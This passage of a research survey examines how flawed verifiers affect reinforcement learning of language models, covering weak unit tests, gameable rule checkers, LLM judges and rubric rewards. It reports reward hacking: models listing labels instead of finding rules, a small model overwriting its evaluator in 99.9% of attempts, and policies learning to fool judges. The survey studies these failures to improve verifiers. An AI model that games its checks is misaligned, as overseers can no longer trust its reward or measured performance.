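A wrong program fails only if some test triggers the fault, so short test suites miss many faults. According to Gupta and Joshi, using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Faulty tests can also reject correct programs. In another study they cite, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of its tests were faulty and rejected the reference solution.

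MBPP, the collection of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used both to study how naturally occurring false positives affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the plan and criteria before seeing any results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. In one arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each arm five times. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

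The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, training with the extra tests led to a final score only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. So the original tests made the model look better during training than it was, but did little measurable harm to what it learned.

Zhang had decided in advance to call the original tests non-inferior if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so the tests met this criterion. The margin was generous, because training raised held-out scores by only about two points in total, and a loss of 1.5 would have removed most of that gain. The upper bound is more informative, because it rules out losing much more than a third of the gain. The experiment can't reliably detect smaller losses, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models, longer programs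 or much longer training.

The average could also hide worse performance on particular problems. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems with weak original tests, the arm trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind. On the other 81, the difference was 0.03 points. But when Zhang repeated the experiment with a small DeepSeek model, that arm finished 1.39 points ahead on the problems with weak tests. These results are too inconsistent to count as evidence of harm.

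The extra tests are not perfect either. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs in the first model's runs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong. In many other cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs. The original tests therefore rewarded fewer wrong programs than the 2,821 failures suggest.

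Zhang could predict which problems would be prone to false positives. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the problems this check had flagged, and 2.1% on the rest. The overall share of false positives hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

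False positives did not spread, even though GRPO sometimes rewarded nothing else. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. Two other models also showed no growth in false positives over 800 steps, although the test for one of them would probably have missed a rise of four points. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, and Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not introduce new ones.

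### Models that list the labels and skip the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes false positives that did spread. In its tasks, a model must find a general rule from examples. The model might be told that train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the model's rule to the example trains and accepts the rule if it predicts every train's direction correctly.

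A model can pass without finding any rule by listing each eastbound train individually, as in "train 0 goes east." The checker accepts this list because it gives the right answer for every example, but the list would be useless for a new train.

The researchers detect such answers by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works afterwards, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist.

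Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 sometimes submitted lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The researchers found 498 lists, 458 of them in answers to the harder half of the tasks. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium and then high increased the number of lists from 0 to 32 and then 84. Some answers were written as rules but named specific cars instead of their properties. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign of pressure to conceal the trick, but the models may have written lists this way just because the instructions asked for a rule.

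The researchers attribute the difference between the models to RLVR, but these models differ in many other ways. Their training experiment is better evidence, because they trained two copies of a model with Olmo 3's method and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary checker, the training reward diverged from the reward under renamed trains. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap began at about step 250 and was 3.5 out of 10 at step 500. With the renaming check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

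### Why only one set of false positives spread

Both checkers made the same mistake every time they saw the same answer, so persistence alone can't explain the difference. It also depends on whether the policy could learn to trigger the mistakes more often. When a wrong program passes three tests, the reason is usually specific to that problem. For example, the program might mishandle negative numbers when none of the tests contains one. Learning to write that program more often doesn't help with the next problem, where the tests miss something else, so no single habit would earn the reward everywhere.

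Listing the labels works on every task without working out the real rule, so it becomes more useful to the policy as the rule gets harder to find. When training rewards a list on one task, the policy also becomes more likely to write lists on others. The opening brace that fooled the tuned DeepSeek model also did not depend on the question.

Programs can also exploit tests through general tricks, such as returning the expected output for each tested input. Zhang searched the false positives for signs of deliberate cheating and found none, but the models were small, and a stronger one might find such a trick. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up overwriting the program in 99.9% of its attempts, while its true success rate was 1.2%. So whether a flaw in a test suite is harmless depends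 on the policy and its permissions as well as on the tests.

The checks that worked blocked the general trick. Renaming the trains, for example, makes any list of them fail, however the model writes it. More tests on the same trains would not have helped there, because a complete list passes all of them.

### Learning only from rejections

If a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, training can ignore the acceptances. This is the idea behind the method of Xu, He and colleagues, called Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which the first section introduced. For each rejected answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is

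(2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a constant. Reducing this loss makes the answer less likely, with a force proportional to 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)). The force is 1 at the start, when Δ is 0, and fades as the answer becomes rarer. If β is 1, it has halved once the answer's probability falls to a third of its reference value. This keeps training from pushing the policy ever further away from answers that it has already abandoned.

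The method then multiplies the loss by the share of answers in the group that the verifier accepted. With 4 of 16 accepted, the weight is 0.25. With none accepted, it is zero, because nothing in the group indicates where the probability should go instead. Accepted answers affect the loss only through this weight, so they get no direct reward. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts can still gain some of the probability that rejected answers lose.

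The researchers measured three kinds of verifier on answers from an untrained Qwen3-4B: public tests for programs, checks of format and basic constraints for logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and the model's own check of its mathematics for errors (OlympiadBench). The last three columns give pass@16 in percent.

| Problems | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Untrained | GRPO | Rejections only |
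|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.62 | 15.89 | 19.52 |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.44 | 36.17 | 39.61 |
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.18 | 43.75 | 50.47 |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.25 | 74.38 | 79.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.78 | 74.44 | 75.33 |

For the smaller model, learning from rejections beat GRPO on all five sets. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO on four and scored slightly lower on OlympiadBench, 76.52 to 76.97. There the verifier rejected only 8.8% of wrong answers, so the method had few rejections to learn from. For the smaller model, the OlympiadBench figures imply a J of about 0.12, and GRPO still gained 0.7 points. This fits the claim that any positive J can help, though a gain that small could easily be chance.

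The results are better evidence that the method works than that it works by ignoring false acceptances. If that were the reason, the advantage over GRPO should be largest where false acceptances are most common. But the largest advantage, 6.7 points, was on CodeContests, where only a fifth of accepted programs were wrong. On TACO, where almost two thirds were wrong, it was 3.6 points. An older method that gives accepted answers a small positive weight also beat GRPO on average. For the smaller model, it did so by 1.8 points, compared with 3.9 for learning from rejections alone. Part of the gain may come from keeping the policy's answers varied, which helps when the policy gets many attempts and would help even with a perfect verifier.

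Single-attempt scores support the same conclusion. On CodeContests, learning from rejections raised the smaller model's success rate by less than two points, to 26.9%, far below GRPO's 37.2%. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO raised it from 26.0% to 29.4%, while learning from rejections lowered it slightly, to 25.3%. With 512 attempts, the order reversed. The model that learned from rejections solved 67.0% of CodeContests problems, while the model trained with GRPO solved fewer than the untrained one. For a user who wants one program and has no way to choose among several, rewarding programs that pass the flawed tests still worked better.

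## What happens when the verifier is a language model

A model judge can assess work that no answer key or test suite covers. Gupta and Joshi find that such judges tend to accept too much, whereas rule checkers tend to reject too much. Huang and colleagues tuned a judge to be more accurate, but the policy they trained still fooled it, so accuracy alone doesn't make a judge safe to train against. Several experiments have compared judges of different quality, and one comes close to finding a threshold.

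### A possible threshold between 81% and 92%

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of several verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. They tested the verifiers on a benchmark of human-checked verdicts, then used them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Verifiers with 81% accuracy or lower left the policy worse than it began, while those with 92% or higher improved it, so the threshold seems to fall between those figures.

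On a benchmark where half of the answers are right, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so these figures would correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.84. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy should still improve at a J of 0.62 if the judge's errors are random. Either the weaker judges made systematic errors, or they were less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark.

The experiment tested too few judges to locate a threshold. The judges differ in more than accuracy, and an 11-point accuracy gap separates the two groups, so the effect of accuracy could be gradual or abrupt. The accuracy figures also come from a single benchmark, on which the rule checker Math-Verify, another verifier in the experiment, scored only 45.9%. Yet Huang and colleagues' policy gained 14 points on mathematics tests when it trained with Math-Verify alone.

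The same judges would score differently on a harder benchmark. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost about 8. A judge that scores 92% on ordinary items could score in the low 70s on hard ones, so a threshold stated as a percentage would also change with the benchmark's difficulty.

### Two judges for the same programming task

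Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their programming experiment with a language model judge, which read a program and its three tests and predicted which tests would pass. They used two judges, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The policy, Qwen3 8B, initially scored 0.487 on the real tests.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak score | Final score | Step of the peak |
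|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 39 |
| 30B judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 179 |
| Real tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 209 (average) |

At their peaks, the policy trained with the larger judge achieved 93% of the clean gain, and the policy trained with the smaller judge achieved 53%. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. The smaller judge had lower precision, which suggests that it accepted more incorrect ones.

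It is hard to attach an accuracy figure to either result, because the researchers measured each judge only on programs from the policy it was training, and a judge's precision depends on how good that policy is. A fair comparison would require testing both judges on the same programs.

Even with the smaller judge, the policy ended better than it began, but this may be weak evidence that the judge's verdicts helped. The same researchers' run with both error rates at 50%, where verdicts carry no information, peaked higher, at 0.781, so much of the gain may come from better formatting. Each judge was used in only one run, so chance could also explain part of the difference between them.

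### Learned rewards that help and then harm

When the 4B judge supplied the reward, its scores kept rising while the policy's results on the real tests got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this pattern systematically for learned rewards, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human preferences. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised policies against the imitations and tracked the gold model's score, which rose at first and then fell.

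For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

On this curve, training against any reward model with positive α and β helps at first and does harm if it goes on long enough. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends on how far the designer intends to move the policy. According to the summary in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and that larger reward models led to less overoptimisation. Policy size made little difference, although they compared only two sizes.

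The curve was fitted to one set of experiments, and its gold score also came from a model. Two studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi show similar failures with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In the other, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which means that much of what the policy had learned was a style that the reward model scored highly.

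### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang trained two small Qwen policies on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang gave them the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was right, without letting them reason first. The reward was a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang ran each pair two to four times, for at least 150 steps per run, with no KL penalty.

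Wang measured the quality of a judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. To calculate false positive rates, Wang set each pair's cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training, then kept it fixed. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

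| Judge | AUC at the start | FPR at the start | FPR in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

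At this cut-off, the starting J ranged from 0.25 to 0.64 across the 12 pairs. If the errors had been random, every policy should have improved. Instead, no pair's average accuracy ever rose more than four points above its starting value, and with the weaker judges it fell far below. The harm to accuracy grew as AUC fell, but the table shows no sharp threshold above which a judge is safe. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

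Training with correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for that policy's lack of progress. Correct rewards raised the smaller policy's accuracy by only 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +5.9, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against the judge. However, the smaller policy's fall to 2% accuracy with OLMo-2-1B as the judge is strong evidence against that judge.

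To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang expressed the rise in FPR as a share of the largest possible rise. This share had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size predicted the share poorly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

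A rival explanation is that hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang compared the 0.5B policy and a 3B judge with the 1.5B policy and a 7B judge. The first pair had the wider gap in capability, but its policy fooled the judge more completely and 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the rival explanation, although 12 overlapping pairs are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a model that is clearly stronger than its judge.

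The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, which the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy did every step correctly until the final sum, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A filter for strange text would not catch such answers, and a judge without a reference answer has to redo the arithmetic to notice the mistake. Other judges accept empty or content-free answers, and Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which policies converged on such answers.

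Training accuracy alone could have made these runs look successful. With the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from about 51% to 74%, but most of that rise came from the policy becoming more consistent. After 50 steps, its accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points when Wang sampled answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero, when the policy chose the most probable token at each step. Training with correct rewards produced the same early effect.

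Both policies were small, and the judges gave verdicts without first reasoning through the problem. Judges that reason first may be harder to exploit, but Wang cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge partly by writing adversarial outputs.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

AUC summarises how well a judge ranks answers but doesn't show which wrong answers it ranks too high. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true reward exactly and give the verifier one flaw at a time. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it would use and its level of authorisation. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for software to work out exactly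 which features determine each decision.

A model with four billion parameters had to state the decision and name the features behind it. The exact reward combines precision, the share of named features that matter, and recall, the share of the deciding features that the model names:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose exactly three features determine a decision. An explanation that names only those three features gets a score of 1. One that also names five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

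The seven flawed verifiers worked as follows:

- An outcome-only verifier checked the decision and ignored the reasons.
- A sufficiency verifier checked whether the named features were enough to fix the decision.
- A recall-only verifier ignored irrelevant features.
- A noisy verifier misread at random which features the model had named.
- A coarse verifier could not tell related features apart.
- An outdated verifier lacked one of the rules.
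- A language model read the explanation in place of the software that normally extracted the named features.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives this error for some of the verifiers, along with the trained model's true score on held-out rules after 150 training steps. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

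| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The outcome-only verifier ranked explanations no better than chance, yet it did less harm than the sufficiency verifier, which ranked the better explanation higher about four times in five. The model soon stated the right decision every time, so the outcome-only verifier gave every answer the maximum score. It therefore provided no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model drifted only a little.

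The sufficiency verifier gave the trained model an average score of 0.940, even though the model's true score had fallen below its starting value. The model had learned to name eight features when three were enough. Naming almost every feature reliably includes the few that matter, and the verifier did not penalise the extra ones. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness, and training against it led to the same behaviour.

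Random misreading only weakened training. For a given selection error, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did more than twice as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. The sufficiency verifier also did some damage in all ten replication runs, which covered other models and software, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The amount of damage varied too much to predict the loss from a given selection error. One of the coarse verifier's two runs finished about ten points below the better clean run, though Arunkumar and colleagues count that verifier as harmless.

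Training with the language-model judge worked about as well as training on the exact reward, but this judge only had to identify the features that an explanation named. Software then calculated whether they were the right ones. In Wang's experiment, the judges had to decide for themselves whether an answer was correct. The comparison suggests that a designer should use a judge only for the part of the check that needs language and leave the rest to a program.

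### Rubrics: wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

The sufficiency verifier applied its criterion without error, but the criterion left out something the designer wanted. This can also happen with rubrics, which developers use to train models on open-ended tasks such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

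r = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

A rubric for a question about treatment might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor and 2 for explaining the side effects. A response that does only the first two should receive a score of 0.8. If the judge wrongly credits it with explaining the side effects, it receives 1.0, an error that a better judge would correct.

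Suppose that a response does all three but recommends ten times the safe dose. No criterion covers the dose, so a flawless judge gives the response 1.0. A better judge would not help, because the fault is in the rubric. Testing the judge's accuracy would not reveal the fault either, because the judge has a J of 1 when measured against the rubric's own criteria.

To repair a rubric-based reward, a designer first has to find out whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used a panel of judges as a reference to separate the two kinds of failure. In principle, the training judge is at fault if stronger judges applying the same criteria disagree with it, and the rubric is at fault if they agree with it but the policy's responses are still getting worse.

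Even with a fixed rubric, the judge with the most accurate verdicts may not give the most useful reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. They compared judges that answered true or false for each criterion with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies.

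Ratings led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet ratings made that judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked them. Ratings probably helped anyway because they produced fewer ties. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the rewards give GRPO no information about which response in those pairs is better. Ratings can separate such responses even if they sometimes misjudge whether a response meets a criterion.

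The gains were modest. The largest for GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions, and some others were smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of judge had a more consistent effect. With the same rubric and form of verdict, training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge produced a better policy than training with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 comparisons. Agreement with the correct verdicts measured only part of a judge's quality.

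Whether a judge gave its verdict before or after its critique also made a difference. Judges that gave the verdict first trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, compared with three for judges that wrote the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. The verdict-first judges also had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, so judge accuracy and policy performance mostly agreed here.

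Language models, not people, produced all of these scores. Three models decided the correct verdicts by vote, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. It belongs to the same family as the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B. If the two models share a bias, a policy that learned to satisfy it would score higher than it should.

### When a panel of judges helps

Asking several judges also helps less when they share preferences, because their errors are then correlated. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, n equally reliable judges count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Xin derived this formula for one checker's errors on several answers, but it also applies to several judges' errors on one answer.

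*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. Setting 9 / (1 + 8ρ) equal to 2 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.6 independent votes, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. After the first few judges, money is better spent on one that makes different mistakes than on more of the same kind.

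A small panel can still be worthwhile. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 10.4% of wrong answers and rejects 2.8% of right ones, which raises J to 0.87. If all three share a single verdict 44% of the time and judge independently otherwise, J rises to 0.79, a little over half of the improvement from fully independent errors.

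These calculations apply to a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training can shift towards wrong answers that most of the panel accepts. Two judges that miss the same mistake can outvote a third that always catches it. Requiring all three to accept would prevent this, but if their errors were independent, right answers would pass only 73% of the time. Any kind of wrong answer that passed more often than that could still come to dominate the policy's output.

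Wang tested whether answers that fooled one judge would also fool another. Llama-3.2-3B rescored the wrong answers that policies had learned to write for Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge had little or no effect on the Llama model. Those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges raised its false positive rate by 7% to 36% of the largest possible rise, though some of the answers written for the 7B judge were actually right.

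A second judge from another family would therefore have caught many of these answers. But the policies had been trained only on rewards from the Qwen judge. When Llama-3.2-3B supplied the reward, both policies learned to fool it, and its FPR reached 91%. Training with a panel that included it would reward any answer that fooled enough of the judges, though such answers may be harder to find than those that fool a single judge.

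## Whether accuracy measured beforehand predicts the result

Designers usually test a verifier before training, on answers from the untrained model or from other models. The J from such a test holds for the whole run only if the verifier's error rates stay fixed. The error rates of Wang's judges changed when policies learned to fool them. Error rates can also change when a policy gets better at its task.

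### Better policies make subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve the same problems and then had each model check all the solutions without a reference answer. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These percentages are its FPR. J can't exceed 1 − FPR, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's solutions.

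The researchers compared the models on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so that all the models faced the same questions. They found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

The verifiers accepted most correct solutions from any model, and slightly more from strong ones. They rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. In the hard group, the verifier had made such a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. The false negative rate may therefore rise if training moves on to harder problems as the policy improves.

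A more capable judge does not always solve this. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the verifiers' accuracy on right solutions and on wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, which is a J of 0.3.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. A policy may keep making the same kinds of mistake as it improves. In Zhang's runs with short unit tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong barely changed. But the untrained policy's mistakes are probably among the easiest that a judge without an answer key will have to catch, so a J measured on them is likely to be too high.

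### Equal scores, different results

Even on a fixed set of answers, J and AUC don't show which wrong answers a verifier gives the highest scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows when this matters for rejection sampling, which draws answers from a model until one scores above a threshold, and for best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Their analysis uses the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers it accepts, T, against the share of wrong answers it accepts, F, as the threshold varies. AUC is the area under this curve. If a share π of the model's answers is right, the accuracy of rejection sampling is

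πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

A stricter threshold moves F towards zero. If T also falls to zero, the ratio T/F approaches the slope of the curve at its starting point, s, and accuracy approaches

πs / (πs + 1 − π)

Best-of-N has the same limit as N grows. If some threshold accepts right answers but no wrong ones, the limit is 100%. In either case, the result of heavy selection depends only on the part of the ROC curve near zero false positives, while AUC averages over the whole curve.

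Suppose two judges each sort a model's answers into a top and a bottom band and rank them at random within each band. The model is right 20% of the time.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the top band | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers in the top band | 10% | 40% |
| J, if the judge accepts the top band | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, best of 2 | 28% | 28% |
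| Accuracy, best of very many | 60% | 36% |

The judges are equally useful for choosing between two answers, because best-of-2 accuracy depends only on π and AUC. When there are many answers, the choice always comes from the top band, where the lenient judge puts four times as many wrong answers as the other judge.

Dorner and colleagues saw the same pattern on a GSM8K question, where different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy with up to three answers and then diverged. They also prove that, without further assumptions, a short test can't predict final accuracy, because verifiers that perform almost identically up to any chosen number of samples can end up at 0% or 100%.

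These theorems concern choosing among answers from a fixed model, not training. A further result covers training by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, for a verifier that always gives the same answer the same verdict. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to accepted answers. Its accuracy therefore approaches the verifier's precision on the starting model's answers, which is 60% if the strict judge accepts its top band.

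Rad and colleagues' equation predicts an accuracy of 100% for the same J of 0.5, because it assumes random errors. Here, some wrong answers earn the full reward every time, and nothing in training makes them less likely. Dorner and colleagues say only that their result "suggests" a similar limit for training. A real run could end below that limit if the accepted wrong answers are easier for the policy to produce than right ones, or above it if what the policy learns from right answers carries over to other questions.

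### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a designer tests a verifier on 300 answers known to be wrong, and it rejects them all. If its true false positive rate (FPR) were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once f passes 1%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. In general, if a verifier accepts none of n wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 3/n.

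An FPR near 1% can still matter. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the verifier's FPR was 1.25% at the start, and training eventually ruined the policy. An audit of 300 wrong answers would probably catch that flaw, but it would have about a 97% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one answer in 10,000. Training can involve far more answers than the audit. The main runs by Egashira and colleagues produced 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all, so such a trigger would appear about 13 times even if training never made it more common. To establish that the FPR is at most one in 10,000, the designer would need to audit about 30,000 wrong answers.

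Collecting wrong answers gets harder as the policy improves. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the designer has to label about 3,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones. The designer also learns less from several answers to the same question than from answers to different questions. If the 300 came from only 30 questions, and errors had the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, they would provide only as much information as about 52 independent answers, and the limit on the FPR would be almost 6%.

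A random sample also contains only the kinds of answers the policy already gives. Answers written to fool the verifier, like the empty and manipulative ones that Huang and colleagues wrote, can expose a rare flaw with far fewer answers, but only if someone thinks of the right kind to try.

### When a new audit misleads

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that one way of tracking a verifier's error rates as they change fails because the policy has improved.

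Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is correct and appears in a box, and a separate checker looks for the box. The designer tests this checker on the policy's latest answers by calculating how well its scores predict overall success. Let q be the share of failed answers that do have a box. The checker's AUC is

AUC = (1 − q)A₁ + qA₂

where A₁ is the probability that it ranks a success above a failure without a box, and A₂ is the probability that it ranks a success above a failure with one. A perfect box checker has an A₁ of 1. But it gives all boxed answers the same score, so its A₂ is 0.5 and its AUC is 1 − q/2.

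The researchers trained a Qwen model on GSM8K with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The share of answers that were boxed rose from 42% to 98%, and overall success rose from 30% to 65%. The share of failures that were boxed, q, rose from 0.16 to 0.96. As a result, the AUC of a perfect box checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519, barely better than guessing. The learned checker's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although it still ranked successes above unboxed failures 99.5% of the time.

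Such an audit can even rank the worse of two checkers higher. In an engine-design task where q had reached 0.97, an imperfect feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.532, while a perfect one had 0.515. The imperfect checker's scores happened to carry a little information about the other condition for success.

Retraining a good checker in response to the audit can then make it worse. In a third task, models designed software for processing heart recordings within memory and running-time limits. The researchers started with checkers that identified violations of these limits perfectly and retrained them on the trained policy's outputs, using overall success as the label. On the untrained policy's outputs, the checkers' AUC for detecting violations fell from 1 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the researchers used the retrained checkers to choose among 16 designs, the chosen design broke the limits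 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often.

Correct labels did not always prevent the damage. The trained policy rarely broke the limits, so its outputs contained few violations to learn from. In one setting, the AUC fell to 0.765 even with correct labels. Mixing in outputs from the untrained policy kept the AUC at 1.

Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on answers that fail the condition it checks. This takes more work as those failures become rarer. To find 100 unboxed failures, a designer would have to sort through about 120 failed answers when q is 0.16 and 2,500 when it is 0.96. Stored failures from earlier in training are easier to collect, but they don't include the policy's newest mistakes.

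A fall in AUC can also be a sign that the checker really is failing. In another test, the researchers optimised designs against a checker until it rated them 99.99% likely to be feasible, although only 1.8% were. AUC fell in that audit too, so the fall alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The problem affects only checkers that judge one part of a task, so a designer who audits a verifier of complete answers against complete correctness avoids it. It matters most for rubrics and for rewards that combine format with correctness. The evidence comes from small checkers and policies trained offline, and nobody has tested how retraining affects a large model judge.

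### Why training records can't reveal the errors

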